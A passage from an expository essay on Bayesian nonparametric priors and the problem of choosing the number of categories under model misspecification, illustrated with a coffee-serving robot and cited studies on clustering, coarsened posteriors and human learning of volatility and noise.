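The positive number $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. With $\alpha=1$, the second customer is equally likely to join the first or to sit alone. The 41st starts a new table with probability 1/41, or 2.4 percent, and the 4,001st with probability 0.025 percent. These chances shrink, but slowly enough that new tables never stop opening. The expected number of occupied tables after $n$ customers is

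$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i-1}\approx\alpha\ln n,$$

which for $\alpha=1$ comes to 4.3 after 40 customers and 8.9 after 4,000.

Customers arrive one by one, but the probability of a grouping depends only on the sizes of the groups, not the order in which customers arrive. With three customers and $\alpha=1$, the chance that the first two share a table and the third sits alone is ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, and so is the chance that the first sits alone and the other two share. An agent can therefore revise an earlier decision as later readings come in, returning an odd reading to the main category or moving it into a new one.

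The process only sorts observations into categories. To make predictions, the model also needs a distribution for each category, whose parameters it draws from a common prior when it creates the category. The combination is a Dirichlet process mixture.

### When a new category becomes the likelier explanation

Suppose the robot starts recording the temperature of the coffee at the owner's first sip. The first 40 readings form one category, centred on 60 degrees with a variance of 1. A new category (a different drink, perhaps, or a guest) would also have readings with a variance of 1 around its own centre, but the robot doesn't know where that centre would be. If its prior for the centre has a variance of 100 around 60 degrees, it predicts the first reading of a new category with a variance of 101. For a reading $x$ degrees away from 60, the odds of a new category against the old one are

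$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{101}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{x^2}{2}\cdot\frac{100}{101}\right).$$

The fraction $\alpha/n$ is the prior odds of opening a new table, which fall as the old category gains readings. The factor $1/\sqrt{101}$ lowers the odds because a new category spreads its probability over a wide range of temperatures. The exponential raises them when the old category makes a reading very improbable. With $\alpha=1$, the odds reach even at about 3.5 degrees, or 3.5 standard deviations. After 4,000 readings in the old category, they reach even at about 4.6 degrees.

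| Distance from the old centre | Odds of a new category after 40 readings | After 4,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| 4 degrees | 6.9 | 0.07 |
| 5 degrees | 590 | 5.9 |

The threshold should rise as the record grows, because a longer record contains more extreme readings by chance. About one normal reading in 2,000 lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, so 4,000 ordinary sips would yield about two. A robot that kept its old threshold would invent a category for each. After 40 readings, the factor $\alpha/n$ adds 5.3 bits, the same number needed to name one delivery among 40 as an exception.

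Under this prior, repeated surprises also raise the odds of a new category. A single reading of 63 degrees leaves the odds nearly 5 to 1 against one. After three readings of 63, the odds are 1.2 to 1 in favour of their forming a new category together rather than all belonging to the old one, and a fourth raises the odds to about 6 to 1. Ordinary inference accumulates this evidence without a separate test.

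### Adding features instead of categories

The Chinese restaurant process assigns each observation to one category, but a delivery can be late, in the evening and during a visit from the owner's sister all at once. With ten such yes-or-no features, a model built on exclusive categories might need 1,024 categories to cover every combination. The Indian buffet process lets each observation have several features. Observations are customers passing along an infinite row of dishes, which represent features. The $i$-th customer takes each previously sampled dish $k$ with probability $m_k/i$, where $m_k$ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a Poisson-distributed number of new dishes with mean $\alpha/i$. After $n$ customers, the expected number of distinct dishes sampled is $\alpha(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n)$, so with $\alpha=1$ it is again 4.3 after 40 customers.

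Wood, Griffiths and Ghahramani (2006), in *A Non-Parametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Hidden Causes*, used this prior to infer diseases from symptoms. Symptoms play the customers and hidden causes the dishes. If $m$ of the causes linked to a symptom are present in a patient, the patient shows the symptom with probability

$$1-(1-\epsilon)(1-\lambda)^m,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that the symptom appears without a cause and $\lambda$ is the chance that a cause which is present produces it. In their simulations $\epsilon$ was 0.01, $\lambda$ was 0.9, and each cause was present in a tenth of cases. One active cause then makes a symptom 90 percent likely.

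These settings give a threshold much like the one for coffee temperatures. With 40 symptoms, 50 patients and $\alpha=1$, the prior odds are 1 to 40 that a symptom no known cause explains has one new cause of its own rather than none. Such a cause would raise the symptom's expected frequency from 1 percent to 9.9 percent. If three of the 50 patients show the symptom, the odds are still 3.5 to 1 against a new cause; if four do, they are 3 to 1 in favour. While the new cause is linked to only this symptom, it just relabels the symptom's unusual frequency. It starts to predict something once other symptoms of the same patients are linked to it.

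Wood and colleagues generated data with known numbers of hidden causes and compared two algorithms. The first allowed an unlimited number of causes. The second, a standard method called reversible jump, moved between models with different finite numbers of causes. The first slightly overestimated the number of causes but came close whether it started with none or ten. The second persistently found too few when it started with one. It often proposed new causes, but it chose at random which cases each was present in. These choices seldom matched the data, so it soon deleted the new causes. Both methods could represent the right answer, but the second method's search failed to find it in a short run.

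They then applied the unlimited model to 50 stroke patients. Neurologists had located the damage in 14 areas of the brain, but the algorithm was given only the patients' signs, such as weakness on the left side or trouble naming things. It favoured somewhat fewer than 14 causes. Five of the 14 areas occurred in only one patient each, which is little evidence for adding a cause, and the remaining nine are closer to the number the algorithm found. A clinical neurologist judged its groupings rather general but not inappropriately mixed up, and it correctly separated the signs of left-sided and right-sided strokes.

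### What the two settings assume

The decision to add a category is automatic only because someone has already chosen $\alpha$ and the distribution that a new category predicts. Both choices involve strong assumptions about the world.

Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) note in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that any two observations share a category with prior probability $1/(\alpha+1)$. With $\alpha=1$, two randomly chosen readings therefore have an even chance of being of different kinds. The probability that all readings belong to one category is only 1 in 40 for 40 readings, and 1 in 4,000 for 4,000. For 40 readings, the expected number of categories is 1.4 with $\alpha=0.1$, 4.3 with $\alpha=1$ and 16.5 with $\alpha=10$. Whatever the value of $\alpha$, the prior implies that new categories will keep appearing indefinitely, and that a few categories will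 be large and many tiny.

An agent unsure of $\alpha$ can put a prior on it, but must then choose that prior. Vicentini and Jermyn (2025), in *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, examine the common ways of doing so. Many aim for an even spread over the possible numbers of categories, but a prior that achieves this for 10 observations no longer does so for 100, so a robot that keeps collecting data would have to keep changing its prior. Another common choice, a gamma distribution with both parameters close to zero, looks uninformative but puts nearly all its probability on there being a single category. They propose choosing the prior according to the share of all observations that the largest categories should contain, which doesn't depend on the sample size.

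The new category's predictions matter as much as $\alpha$. If the robot widens its prior for a new centre from a standard deviation of 10 degrees to 100, the threshold after 40 readings rises from 3.5 degrees to 4.1. Cutting $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 has almost exactly the same effect. Widening the prior without limit leads back to Bartlett's paradox. A very narrow prior also raises the threshold, to 4.0 degrees for a standard deviation of 1 degree, because a new category centred near the old one predicts distant readings hardly better than the old one does.

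### Too many categories for one normal curve

A model whose prior always leaves room for new categories can fail to settle on one category even when all the data come from one. Miller and Harrison (2013) proved this in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components*. They took readings from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and modelled them with a Dirichlet process mixture whose categories were normal distributions with variance 1, so the model assumed the correct shape for the category. As the readings accumulate, the posterior probability that they form a single category goes to 0.

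This happens because there are many ways to split off a few readings. The prior odds that one particular reading is in its own category, against all $n$ readings being together, are $\alpha/(n-1)$, which is tiny for large $n$. But any of the $n$ readings could be the exception, so the combined odds are $\alpha n/(n-1)$, or about $\alpha$ however long the record. The data do not lower these odds, because a new category predicts central readings worse than the old one but outlying readings better. Over readings from the true distribution, the ratio of the new category's probability to the old one's averages exactly 1.

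In their simplest argument, Miller and Harrison count only these lone readings, which is enough to show that with $\alpha=1$ the probability of a single category cannot settle above 74 percent. In the full proof, they also count larger groups. Splitting off a pair adds prior odds of about $\alpha/2$, a group of three adds about $\alpha/3$, and so on. Because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound, so do the odds of two categories against one. Their *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) shows that the posterior also fails to settle on the true number of categories for many other category shapes, including normal distributions in several dimensions, and for a broader class of priors.

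The mixture can still predict well, because it can approach the true distribution of the readings even if it has extra categories of negligible weight. The robot would then forecast tomorrow's temperature correctly but miscount the kinds of sip. As with a spurious variable, this error matters mainly if the robot uses its categories for more than forecasting.

### Replies to the result

Miller and Harrison suggested a remedy, which is to assume that the number of categories is finite but unknown and put a prior on it. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) shows that this model has its own version of the restaurant process, so algorithms for Dirichlet process mixtures can be used with little change. On simulated data from three normal components, typical groupings contained tiny extra clusters under the Dirichlet process but not under the finite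 model. *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller, 2022) gives general conditions under which the posterior converges to the true number. The result holds for almost all parameter values, but only if the model assumes the correct shape for the categories. Since real categories seldom have exactly the assumed shape, Miller advises "extreme skepticism" about any inferred number.

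The remedy makes the agent slower to accept a real new category. Suppose each additional category is 0.9 times as probable as the last, and all divisions of the observations among the categories are equally likely beforehand. The 2015 formula then gives odds of about 1 to 875 that the 41st reading starts a second category, compared with 1 to 40 under the Chinese restaurant process with $\alpha=1$. The odds are lower because forty readings of one kind are already evidence that there is no second kind, or that it is rare if it exists. A new category becomes the likelier explanation when the coffee is 4.3 degrees off, compared with 3.5 under the Chinese restaurant process. After 4,000 readings, the thresholds are 6.1 and 4.6 degrees.

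Another reply keeps the Dirichlet process but estimates $\alpha$ from the data. Miller and Harrison had held it fixed, whereas most practitioners give it a prior. Ascolani and colleagues proved that with a suitable prior, the posterior can settle on the true number of categories in cases where every fixed $\alpha$ fails. As observations accumulate without new categories, the posterior for $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, and the model becomes less likely to add more categories. Their general theorem requires categories that have a limited range, are spaced too far apart to overlap, and have exactly the shape the model assumes, so it does not cover overlapping normal curves. *CliPS* (2026) nevertheless lists a Dirichlet process mixture with a prior on $\alpha$ as one way to estimate the number of clusters, alongside a prior on the number of components and a finite mixture with deliberately too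 many components.

Learning $\alpha$ can also go badly wrong in a Dirichlet process without the mixture, as *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) shows. Members of a category must then have identical values. Continuous measurements never repeat exactly, so every reading counts as a new category and the estimate of $\alpha$ becomes huge. A large $\alpha$ gives more weight to the initial guess about the whole distribution. With an exponential prior of mean 1 on $\alpha$, that guess still makes up about a third of the final estimate, however much data arrive. With a half-Cauchy prior, which allows very large values more readily, it makes up the whole estimate. Mixtures avoid this problem because they allow values within a category to vary.

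The most recent reply, *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026), disputes how much the miscount matters. It studies data from $K$ true categories whose shape the model specifies correctly. For a fixed and sufficiently large $\alpha$, the number of inferred categories grows like $\log n$, roughly as it does under the prior. But the share of observations outside the $K$ main categories shrinks to zero nearly as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Ascolani concludes that the grouping is close to the true one and that the number of groups is a peculiar way to summarise it.

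Simulations support this, provided the analyst summarises the output well. In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) generated 50 datasets from four normal clusters, the smallest with 1 percent of the observations. With 500 observations per dataset, the finite model and the Dirichlet process gave similar answers, mostly four clusters. With 10,000, the Dirichlet process tended to find too many. But an algorithm for these models produces thousands of groupings, and the analyst normally reports one representative grouping. Choosing it by an information-based measure of distance between groupings gave four clusters in all 50 datasets, while another common method gave 161 clusters in one example. For a robot that acts on its categories, the choice of summary can therefore matter more than the choice between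 the two priors.

### New categories of an old kind

All these results concern the number of categories, after the designer has settled what a category is. Suppose the coffee robot lets its deliveries fall into unlimited categories, each with its own refusal rate, but still records only whether the owner accepted. Its forecast for the next delivery is an average of those rates, which is itself a single refusal rate, so the model is equivalent to the original single-rate model with a different prior on the rate. It makes the same forecast for nine in the evening as for nine in the morning. The robot could put refused deliveries in one category and accepted ones in another, but it couldn't tell which category the next delivery belongs to until the owner had answered.

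The prior becomes useful if the robot also records the hour and a category can have both a typical hour and a refusal rate. Deliveries at around eight in the evening, most of them refused, can then form a category without anyone supplying the word "evening". Someone still has to supply the clock reading and decide that a category is a cluster of hours. If the owner actually refuses every second cup, whatever the time, no number of these clusters will express the rule. A flexible model may keep adding categories when they are the wrong kind for the pattern.

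Le Verrier was in a similar position with Mercury, since adding planets to a model cannot turn it into general relativity. Gershman and Blei recommend nonparametric priors for choosing the number of clusters or features, but warn that these priors are "not a general solution to the model selection problem". In some cases they prefer to compare finite models by Bayes factors or information-based criteria, which requires someone to have thought of the models first.

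## Why slightly wrong models keep adding categories

The sip temperatures in the last example followed a normal curve, as in the robot's model, but real ones would not. A cup can cool for a long time, but it can never be much hotter than the pot, so the readings would trail off further on the cold side than on the hot side. Although there is still only one kind of coffee, two normal curves, a large one and a small one slightly to its left, fit the lopsided readings better than one curve does. Three fit better than two, and no finite number fits perfectly.

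Penalties for complexity only postpone the extra categories. Suppose a second category saves 0.01 bits per reading. The robot must state its centre, its spread and its share of the readings, using about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits for each. After 100 readings, the second category has saved 1 bit, but stating these three values takes about 10. After about 1,600 readings, the category saves more bits than it uses. A third category that saves a further 0.001 bits per reading becomes worthwhile after about 22,000 readings. Miller and Dunson (2015) explain in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* that the gain in fit grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty grows only with $\log n$. The problem doesn't show up in small datasets because they contain too little evidence that the assumed shape is wrong.

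### The divergence theorem

The finite model that Miller and Harrison recommended finds the true number of categories if their shape is exactly right. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved that it fails if the shape is wrong by any amount. Let $f_0$ be the distribution that generates the data and $\Psi$ the family of shapes that the model allows for a category, and suppose that no finite mixture of shapes from $\Psi$ equals $f_0$. Then, under two conditions, the posterior probability of every finite number of categories $k$ vanishes:

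$$\Pi(k\mid x_1,\dots,x_N)\to 0\quad\text{as }N\to\infty .$$

The first condition is that the prior gives some probability to mixtures arbitrarily close to $f_0$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second is that, within the family of shapes, similar parameters give similar shapes, each mixture corresponds to only one set of components and weights, and a component whose parameters become ever more extreme either flattens out or collapses into a spike. Normal curves with unknown means and variances meet this second condition.

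The proof has two steps. First, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to $f_0$. Second, mixtures of at most $k$ components cannot come arbitrarily close to $f_0$. Suppose a sequence of them converged to it. If some component flattened out or collapsed, the sequence could not converge to $f_0$. Otherwise, the limit would be a mixture of at most $k$ components, which contradicts the assumption about $f_0$. So some neighborhood of $f_0$ contains no mixture of $k$ or fewer components, and nearly all the posterior probability ends up inside that neighborhood.

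Limiting the number of categories doesn't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues show that the posterior then typically concentrates on the largest number allowed. When they allowed between one and six categories and generated data from two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, the posterior settled on six. Without the limit, it kept moving to higher numbers as the sample grew from 50 to 10,000. For data from normal distributions, it settled on the right number with or without the limit.

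They also tried much smaller departures, drawing 99 percent of the data from two normal curves and 1 percent from a Laplace distribution. The number of categories again diverged. This is slightly weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the 1 percent formed its own clump, five units from the nearer normal curve. A third category would have been a fair description of that clump, so only the categories beyond the third compensate for the mismatch between the model and the data.

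The same thing happened with gene-expression data, which biologists cluster to find types of cell or tissue. One dataset had 3,008 cells from the mouse cortex and hippocampus, with 558 measurements per cell. The model found the accepted number of cell types in a random subset of 100 cells, but the number grew as Cai and colleagues added more cells. The other dataset had only 203 samples of human lung tissue, with 1,543 measurements each. Again, the smallest subsets gave the accepted number and larger ones exceeded it. An estimate that keeps rising may well match the truth at some sample size, so the early matches are little reason to trust small samples. Cai and colleagues deliberately used a simple cluster shape that ignores correlations between genes. A richer shape might delay the growth, but their theorem implies that the growth would continue unless the shape were exactly right.

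As with the Dirichlet process, the categories become less meaningful, but the forecasts don't get worse. In Miller and Dunson's simulations, a typical fit to 10,000 readings from two skewed groups split them into many small components, and the two groups were no longer recognisable. A robot that stored a serving rule for each component would have rules for kinds of coffee that don't exist.

### Fitting to within a tolerance

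Miller and Dunson propose to stop asking the model for an exact fit. They imagine ideal data that follow the model perfectly and treat the observed data as a slightly corrupted copy. Ordinary Bayesian inference assumes that the two are identical. Their coarsened posterior assumes only that the distributions of the two datasets are within some divergence $R$ of each other, where $R$ is uncertain and averages $1/\alpha$. A good approximation is to raise the likelihood to a power:

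$$\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_i)^{\zeta_n},\qquad \zeta_n=\frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}.$$

The data then count as $n\zeta_n$ observations, which is always less than $\alpha$. With $\alpha=100$, 40 readings count as 29 and 10,000 count as 99. Because the effective sample stops growing, the balance between fit and complexity stops shifting towards fit.

Their simplest illustration is a fair coin whose recorded results are slightly corrupted, so that 51 percent come up heads. Under ordinary Bayesian inference, the probability that the coin is biased approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows. A coarsened posterior that allows for errors of about 2 percentage points ($\alpha=1{,}250$) still favours a fair coin, but correctly rejects it if 56 percent come up heads.

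The same correction separates large differences from trivial ones in the coffee example. Suppose many robots pool records of 40,000 deliveries, half in blue mugs and half in white, and the owners refuse 26 percent of the blue and 24 percent of the white. The difference might come from a quirk in how the robots record refusals. Setting $\alpha=100$ tolerates errors of about 6 percentage points in a refusal rate near 25 percent.

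| Distinction | Deliveries | Ordinary odds | Odds with α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening or earlier | 40 | 493 to 1 for | 65 to 1 for |
| Blue or white mug | 40,000 | about 470 to 1 for | about 5 to 1 against |

The ordinary calculation gives the evening and mug-colour distinctions nearly the same support. Coarsening keeps the evening distinction but rejects mug colour. With more deliveries, mug colour would still be rejected, and the odds for the evening distinction would level off at about 31 million to one.

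Miller and Dunson generated samples of 20 to 10,000 readings from two equally large skew-normal groups, which look like normal curves pushed to one side, and fitted normal mixtures with up to ten components. The ordinary posterior favoured more components as the sample grew. The coarsened posterior, with $\alpha$ set to 100, strongly supported two however large the sample became. They chose 100 because a histogram of 100 readings shows the two groups but not their skew. The choice is sensible, but it means the result depends partly on a person's judgement of a histogram.

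### Checking each category separately

A single tolerance for the whole mixture can go wrong when the categories differ. Li and Huggins (2024), in *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures*, generated data from two skewed clusters. Coarsening found both when they were equal in size and skew. It added a spurious cluster when one was much more skewed than the other, and in all three cases they tried where one cluster held 95 percent of the data.

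Their alternative applies the tolerance to each category. The analyst fits models with one, two, three or more categories and assigns every observation to a category. For each category $k$, the analyst then estimates the divergence $\hat D_k$ between the observations assigned to it and the shape fitted to them. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, extended the method in February 2026 and named it the accumulated cutoff discrepancy criterion. The score for a model with $K$ categories is

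$$\mathcal R^{\rho}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ \hat D_k-\rho\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the misfit that the analyst will tolerate in any one category. The rule is to choose the smallest $K$ with the lowest score. A category that fits to within $\rho$ adds nothing to the score, so splitting it brings no benefit. The 2024 version also weighted each term by the number of observations in the category and added a small charge per category.

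This criterion has a guarantee that coarsening lacks. Li, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing the true number of categories approaches one as data accumulate if two conditions hold. The first is that, with the true number, every category fits to within $\rho$. The second is that every model with fewer categories misses the overall distribution by more than a certain gap. The proof covers mixtures and also matrix factorisation, in which each observation is a sum of contributions from several sources.

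The second condition is hard to meet when $\rho$ is large. Li and Huggins give the gap as $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, on a scale where the greatest possible distance is 1. They later used $\rho=1.16$ for real cells, which makes the gap 0.76. A model with too few categories would then have to be almost as far from the data as a distribution that doesn't overlap with them. The support for using the method on real cells therefore comes mainly from its empirical results.

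The results for the component-wise check are good but not decisive. Li and Huggins used 12 datasets of blood cells that experts had sorted by hand. The same tolerance, about 1.16, worked best on all six calibration datasets, whereas the best $\alpha$ for coarsening had varied widely. On the other six, both methods had an average accuracy of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the component-wise check took 2 hours and coarsening took 30. Li, Nguyen and colleagues added the elbow method to the comparison, and it averaged 0.95. This much older rule of thumb stops adding clusters once further ones barely reduce the spread within them.

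Their larger test used 80 collections of mouse cells with known types. The criterion missed the true number of types by 2.4 on average, compared with 3.4 for the elbow method, about 7 for Seurat and about 31 for SC3. Biologists widely use the last two, which are programs, for this task. The criterion still got the exact number wrong in 85 percent of the collections, usually by finding slightly too many types. An agent could use such an estimate as a rough guide to the number of categories, but shouldn't treat each category as a discovery.

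### Uneven noise and a learned exponent

An agent can be wrong about the noise as well as about the shape of a category, and it may then add structure even though its simplest model already contains the right answer. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, demonstrated this with a problem in which a coin toss decides how each data point is generated. After heads, $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $y$ is pure noise around zero. After tails, both are exactly zero. The best prediction of $y$ is always zero, which the simplest model can express, but every model they considered wrongly assumed the same amount of noise at every $x$.

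As the sample grew, Bayesian inference favoured polynomials of higher and higher degree, and its predictions were poor. The points at exactly zero caused this, although they lie on the correct line. The same method performed very well when Grünwald and van Ommen trained it without those points. They attribute the failure to averaging over many curves, which can assign the data a higher probability than any single curve in the model does. Such an average can be narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, and so imitate the uneven noise that no single curve can express. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem that beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth doesn't rule this out, because this problem violates its regularity conditions.

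Before this experiment, Grünwald and John Langford had proved, in work published in 2004 and 2007, that Bayesian inference can be inconsistent when the model is misspecified, though they used a more artificial classification problem. Choosing models by description length doesn't avoid the problem, because a code built on the marginal likelihood ranks models exactly as Bayes factors do. Grünwald and van Ommen also found serious problems with AIC, BIC and cross-validation in their example.

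Their repair also raises the likelihood to a power, $\eta$, but learns it from the data. Choosing the $\eta$ that gives the data the highest probability does not work, because it tends to leave $\eta$ close to 1, which is ordinary Bayesian inference. Their method, SafeBayes, instead minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\Pi(\cdot\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1},\eta)}\big[-\log f(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big],$$

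where $z_i$ is the pair $(x_i,y_i)$. Each term is the average surprise of the individual hypotheses at the next observation, whereas ordinary Bayesian inference scores the surprise of their averaged prediction. The two scores nearly agree when the hypotheses that still have weight make similar predictions. When those hypotheses disagree and only their average predicts well, the first score is much worse, and the method lowers $\eta$. In an example with 100 points, it chose about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly any worse than ordinary Bayesian inference.

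With SafeBayes, the analyst doesn't have to choose a tolerance, but the method is designed to predict well and its tests here concern regression, so it would not necessarily limit the number of categories. With an exponent fixed at 0.4, the model would still add the spurious second kind of coffee, but after 4,000 readings instead of 1,600. Miller and Dunson's exponent shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, which stops the model from continuing to add categories.

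### What a tolerance can hide

No amount of data can settle how much misfit to tolerate. One kind of coffee with lopsided temperatures and several kinds with normal ones can produce practically the same readings, and the robot needs outside knowledge to prefer the first description. Li, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that no fully general method for setting the tolerance exists, and say that users must know something about how wrong their model is. If similar data with known categories are available, an analyst can choose the tolerance that best recovers those categories. Otherwise, they suggest an unproven heuristic, which is to look for the smallest tolerance at which the chosen number of categories stays the same over a wide range.

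The tolerance is easier to choose when it is expressed in familiar units. Miller and Dunson analysed the birthweights of 2,379 infants with 71 possible predictors. Ordinary inference selected about ten. When they allowed the model to be wrong by about 20 grams, it kept the baby's length, the mother's weight at delivery and, less certainly, the length of the pregnancy. At 45 grams, only the baby's length usually remained. It is much easier for a doctor to judge whether 20 grams matters than whether $\alpha$ should be 500.

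Recent work still leaves the exponent to be chosen. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, March 2026), a review of this fast-moving field, describes several ways to set it. Some match the spread of the posterior to how much the estimates would vary across repeated samples. These methods aim to measure uncertainty about a model's parameters accurately, not to count categories. Jewson notes that a single exponent cannot in general make even that uncertainty accurate for all parameters at once.

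Any tolerance wide enough to absorb a wrong shape can also absorb a real category. Suppose a guest drinks 1 percent of the cups, 3 degrees hotter than the owner does, and each person's cup temperatures follow a normal curve exactly. After 4,000 readings, the ordinary evidence for a second category is about 53 bits, well above the 12 bits needed to state its centre and share. With $\alpha=100$, the evidence is 1.3 bits and stating the centre and share takes 6.6, so the robot will never add a category for the guest, however many cups it serves.

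Checking each category separately carries the same risk. With $\rho$ at 1.16, one normal curve could cover two equally large normal categories until their centres were more than 12 standard deviations apart. The tests on mouse cells could not show how often the criterion misses rare types, because all the types in a collection were equally common. Li, Nguyen and colleagues encountered a rare category when identifying the materials on the ground in an aerial image of a city. One version of the correct answer listed six materials, including metal, which covered only a small part of the image. None of the factorisation algorithms they tried recovered the metal accurately, so they used the version with five materials as the truth, and their criterion chose five.

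## Estimating noise and structure together

The robot's odds for a new category of sip temperature depended on a number it would not normally know, the spread of temperatures within a category. After 40 readings, the odds for a reading 4 degrees off are about 7 to 1 in favour of a new category if the standard deviation is 1 degree, but about 8 to 1 against if it is 1.5 degrees. The robot has to estimate this spread from the same readings it is searching for structure. It will mistake chance for structure if its estimate is too low, and miss real structure if it is too high.

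### Separating drift from noise

The simplest version of the problem has one hidden quantity that drifts. Suppose the temperature $x$ at which the owner likes coffee changes slightly from one delivery to the next, and the robot measures it with some error:

$$x_t=x_{t-1}+w_t,\qquad y_t=x_t+e_t .$$

The drift steps $w$ have variance $v$, the measurement errors $e$ have variance $s$, and all of them are independent. Psychologists who study learning call $v$ volatility and $s$ stochasticity. Both make the readings harder to predict, so the robot cannot tell from the size of its prediction errors which one is responsible.

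The order of the readings does. The difference between successive readings is $d_t=y_t-y_{t-1}=w_t+e_t-e_{t-1}$, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(d_t)=v+2s,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(d_t,d_{t-1})=-s .$$

The covariance between consecutive differences is negative because a reading that is too high by chance produces a rise followed by a fall. A drift step appears in only one difference, so it adds nothing to the covariance.

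Suppose the differences have a variance of 3 and a covariance of −1. The noise variance is then 1, and the drift variance is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. If the covariance is −1.5 instead, the noise variance is 1.5 and the drift variance is 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0, so the owner's preference never moved and all the variation is noise. Accurate estimates require a long record. In the first case, the estimated drift variance has a standard error of about 0.75 after 40 readings, so the robot could not rule out a steady preference. After 4,000 readings, the standard error is about 0.07.

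The two sources call for opposite responses to an error. The best learner for this model, the Kalman filter, moves its estimate $m$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of each error, called the learning rate:

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\alpha_t\,(y_t-m_t),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{u_t+v}{u_t+v+s},$$

where $u_t$ is the learner's remaining uncertainty about the hidden quantity, expressed as a variance. Drift makes old readings out of date, which raises the learning rate. Noise makes the latest reading less reliable, which lowers it. With $v=s=1$, the rate settles at 0.62, so a reading of 63 moves an estimate of 60 to about 61.9. If the data are pure noise, the best estimate is a plain average, and a 41st reading of 63 moves it only to about 60.07.

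### Blaming the wrong source

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, built a learner that estimates both variances and allows both to change. No exact solution exists, so the program keeps many guesses about the pair, runs a Kalman filter for each, and gives more weight to the guesses that predict well. They then disabled one part at a time, producing one learner that could not represent changes in noise and another that could not represent changes in volatility. In simulations, each responded in the wrong direction to changes in the source it could not represent.

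A simplified calculation shows why. Both variances start at 1, and then one increases. The damaged learner keeps its estimate of that one at 1 and adjusts its estimate of the other until the differences have the right variance.

| What increases | Variance of differences | Covariance | Correct learning rate | Damaged learner's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | −1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Noise variance, from 1 to 2 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
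| Drift variance, from 1 to 3 | 5 | −1 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Either change raises the variance to 5, and only the covariance distinguishes them. A learner that cannot represent extra noise must attribute the extra variance to drift, so it learns faster when it should slow down.

The full model also accounts for an old disagreement about whether surprise speeds up or slows down learning in animals. In one experiment, rats learned that a tone preceded a moderate shock. Omitting the shock on a few trials at the end of this training made them learn faster when the shock later became stronger. But animals that received food after only half of the signals are slower to change when the food stops than animals that received it every time. Piray and Daw reproduced both results with the model, in which a sudden irregularity after a steady run suggests change, while uniform irregularity suggests noise.

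A change in the training schedule sped up learning in healthy rats but slowed it in rats with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and reward. The model predicts this reversal in a learner that mistakes change for noise. The rat results were already published, however, so the model explained them after the fact.

### Experiments with people

Piray and Daw (2024) tested this directly in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*. They asked people to move a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by an invisible bird, whose movement created drift while the wind added noise. Four blocks combined a drift variance of 4 or 49 with a noise variance of 16 or 64, for which the ideal learning rate ranges from 0.22 to 0.79. In the first experiment, with 223 participants, learning rates rose with drift and fell with noise on average.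 However, about 30 percent of participants changed their learning rates in the wrong direction in response to noise, and 35 percent did so in response to drift. People also seemed to use the order of their errors, since their learning rates rose after two errors in the same direction and fell after two in opposite directions.

*Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) reports a different result. Its 70 participants chose between two shapes in six blocks of 60 trials, learning how much money each shape tended to win and lose. The average amounts either stayed fixed or jumped every 9 to 15 trials, with high or low noise around them. High noise and frequent jumps produced a similar range of amounts, so participants had to use the order of the outcomes to tell them apart. They correctly raised their learning rates when the averages jumped. Noise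 had no consistent effect overall, but when the averages were fixed, participants raised their learning rates as noise rose, when they should have lowered them. This effect was modest (p = 0.03). *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* (October 2025) also reports no general fall in learning rates under high noise.

Pulcu and Browning compared their participants with a Bayesian model of the task. The intact model lowered its learning rate when noise rose. A version that could not track changes in noise raised its learning rate instead, by much more than people did. A version with coarse estimates, which often mistook high noise for high volatility, matched participants best. This match is weak evidence, because Pulcu and Browning had set the coarseness to fit each participant's choices. Pupil size gave a more independent check. Participants' pupils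 were larger when the coarse model estimated high volatility or low noise, while the true levels in each block did not predict pupil size in this way.

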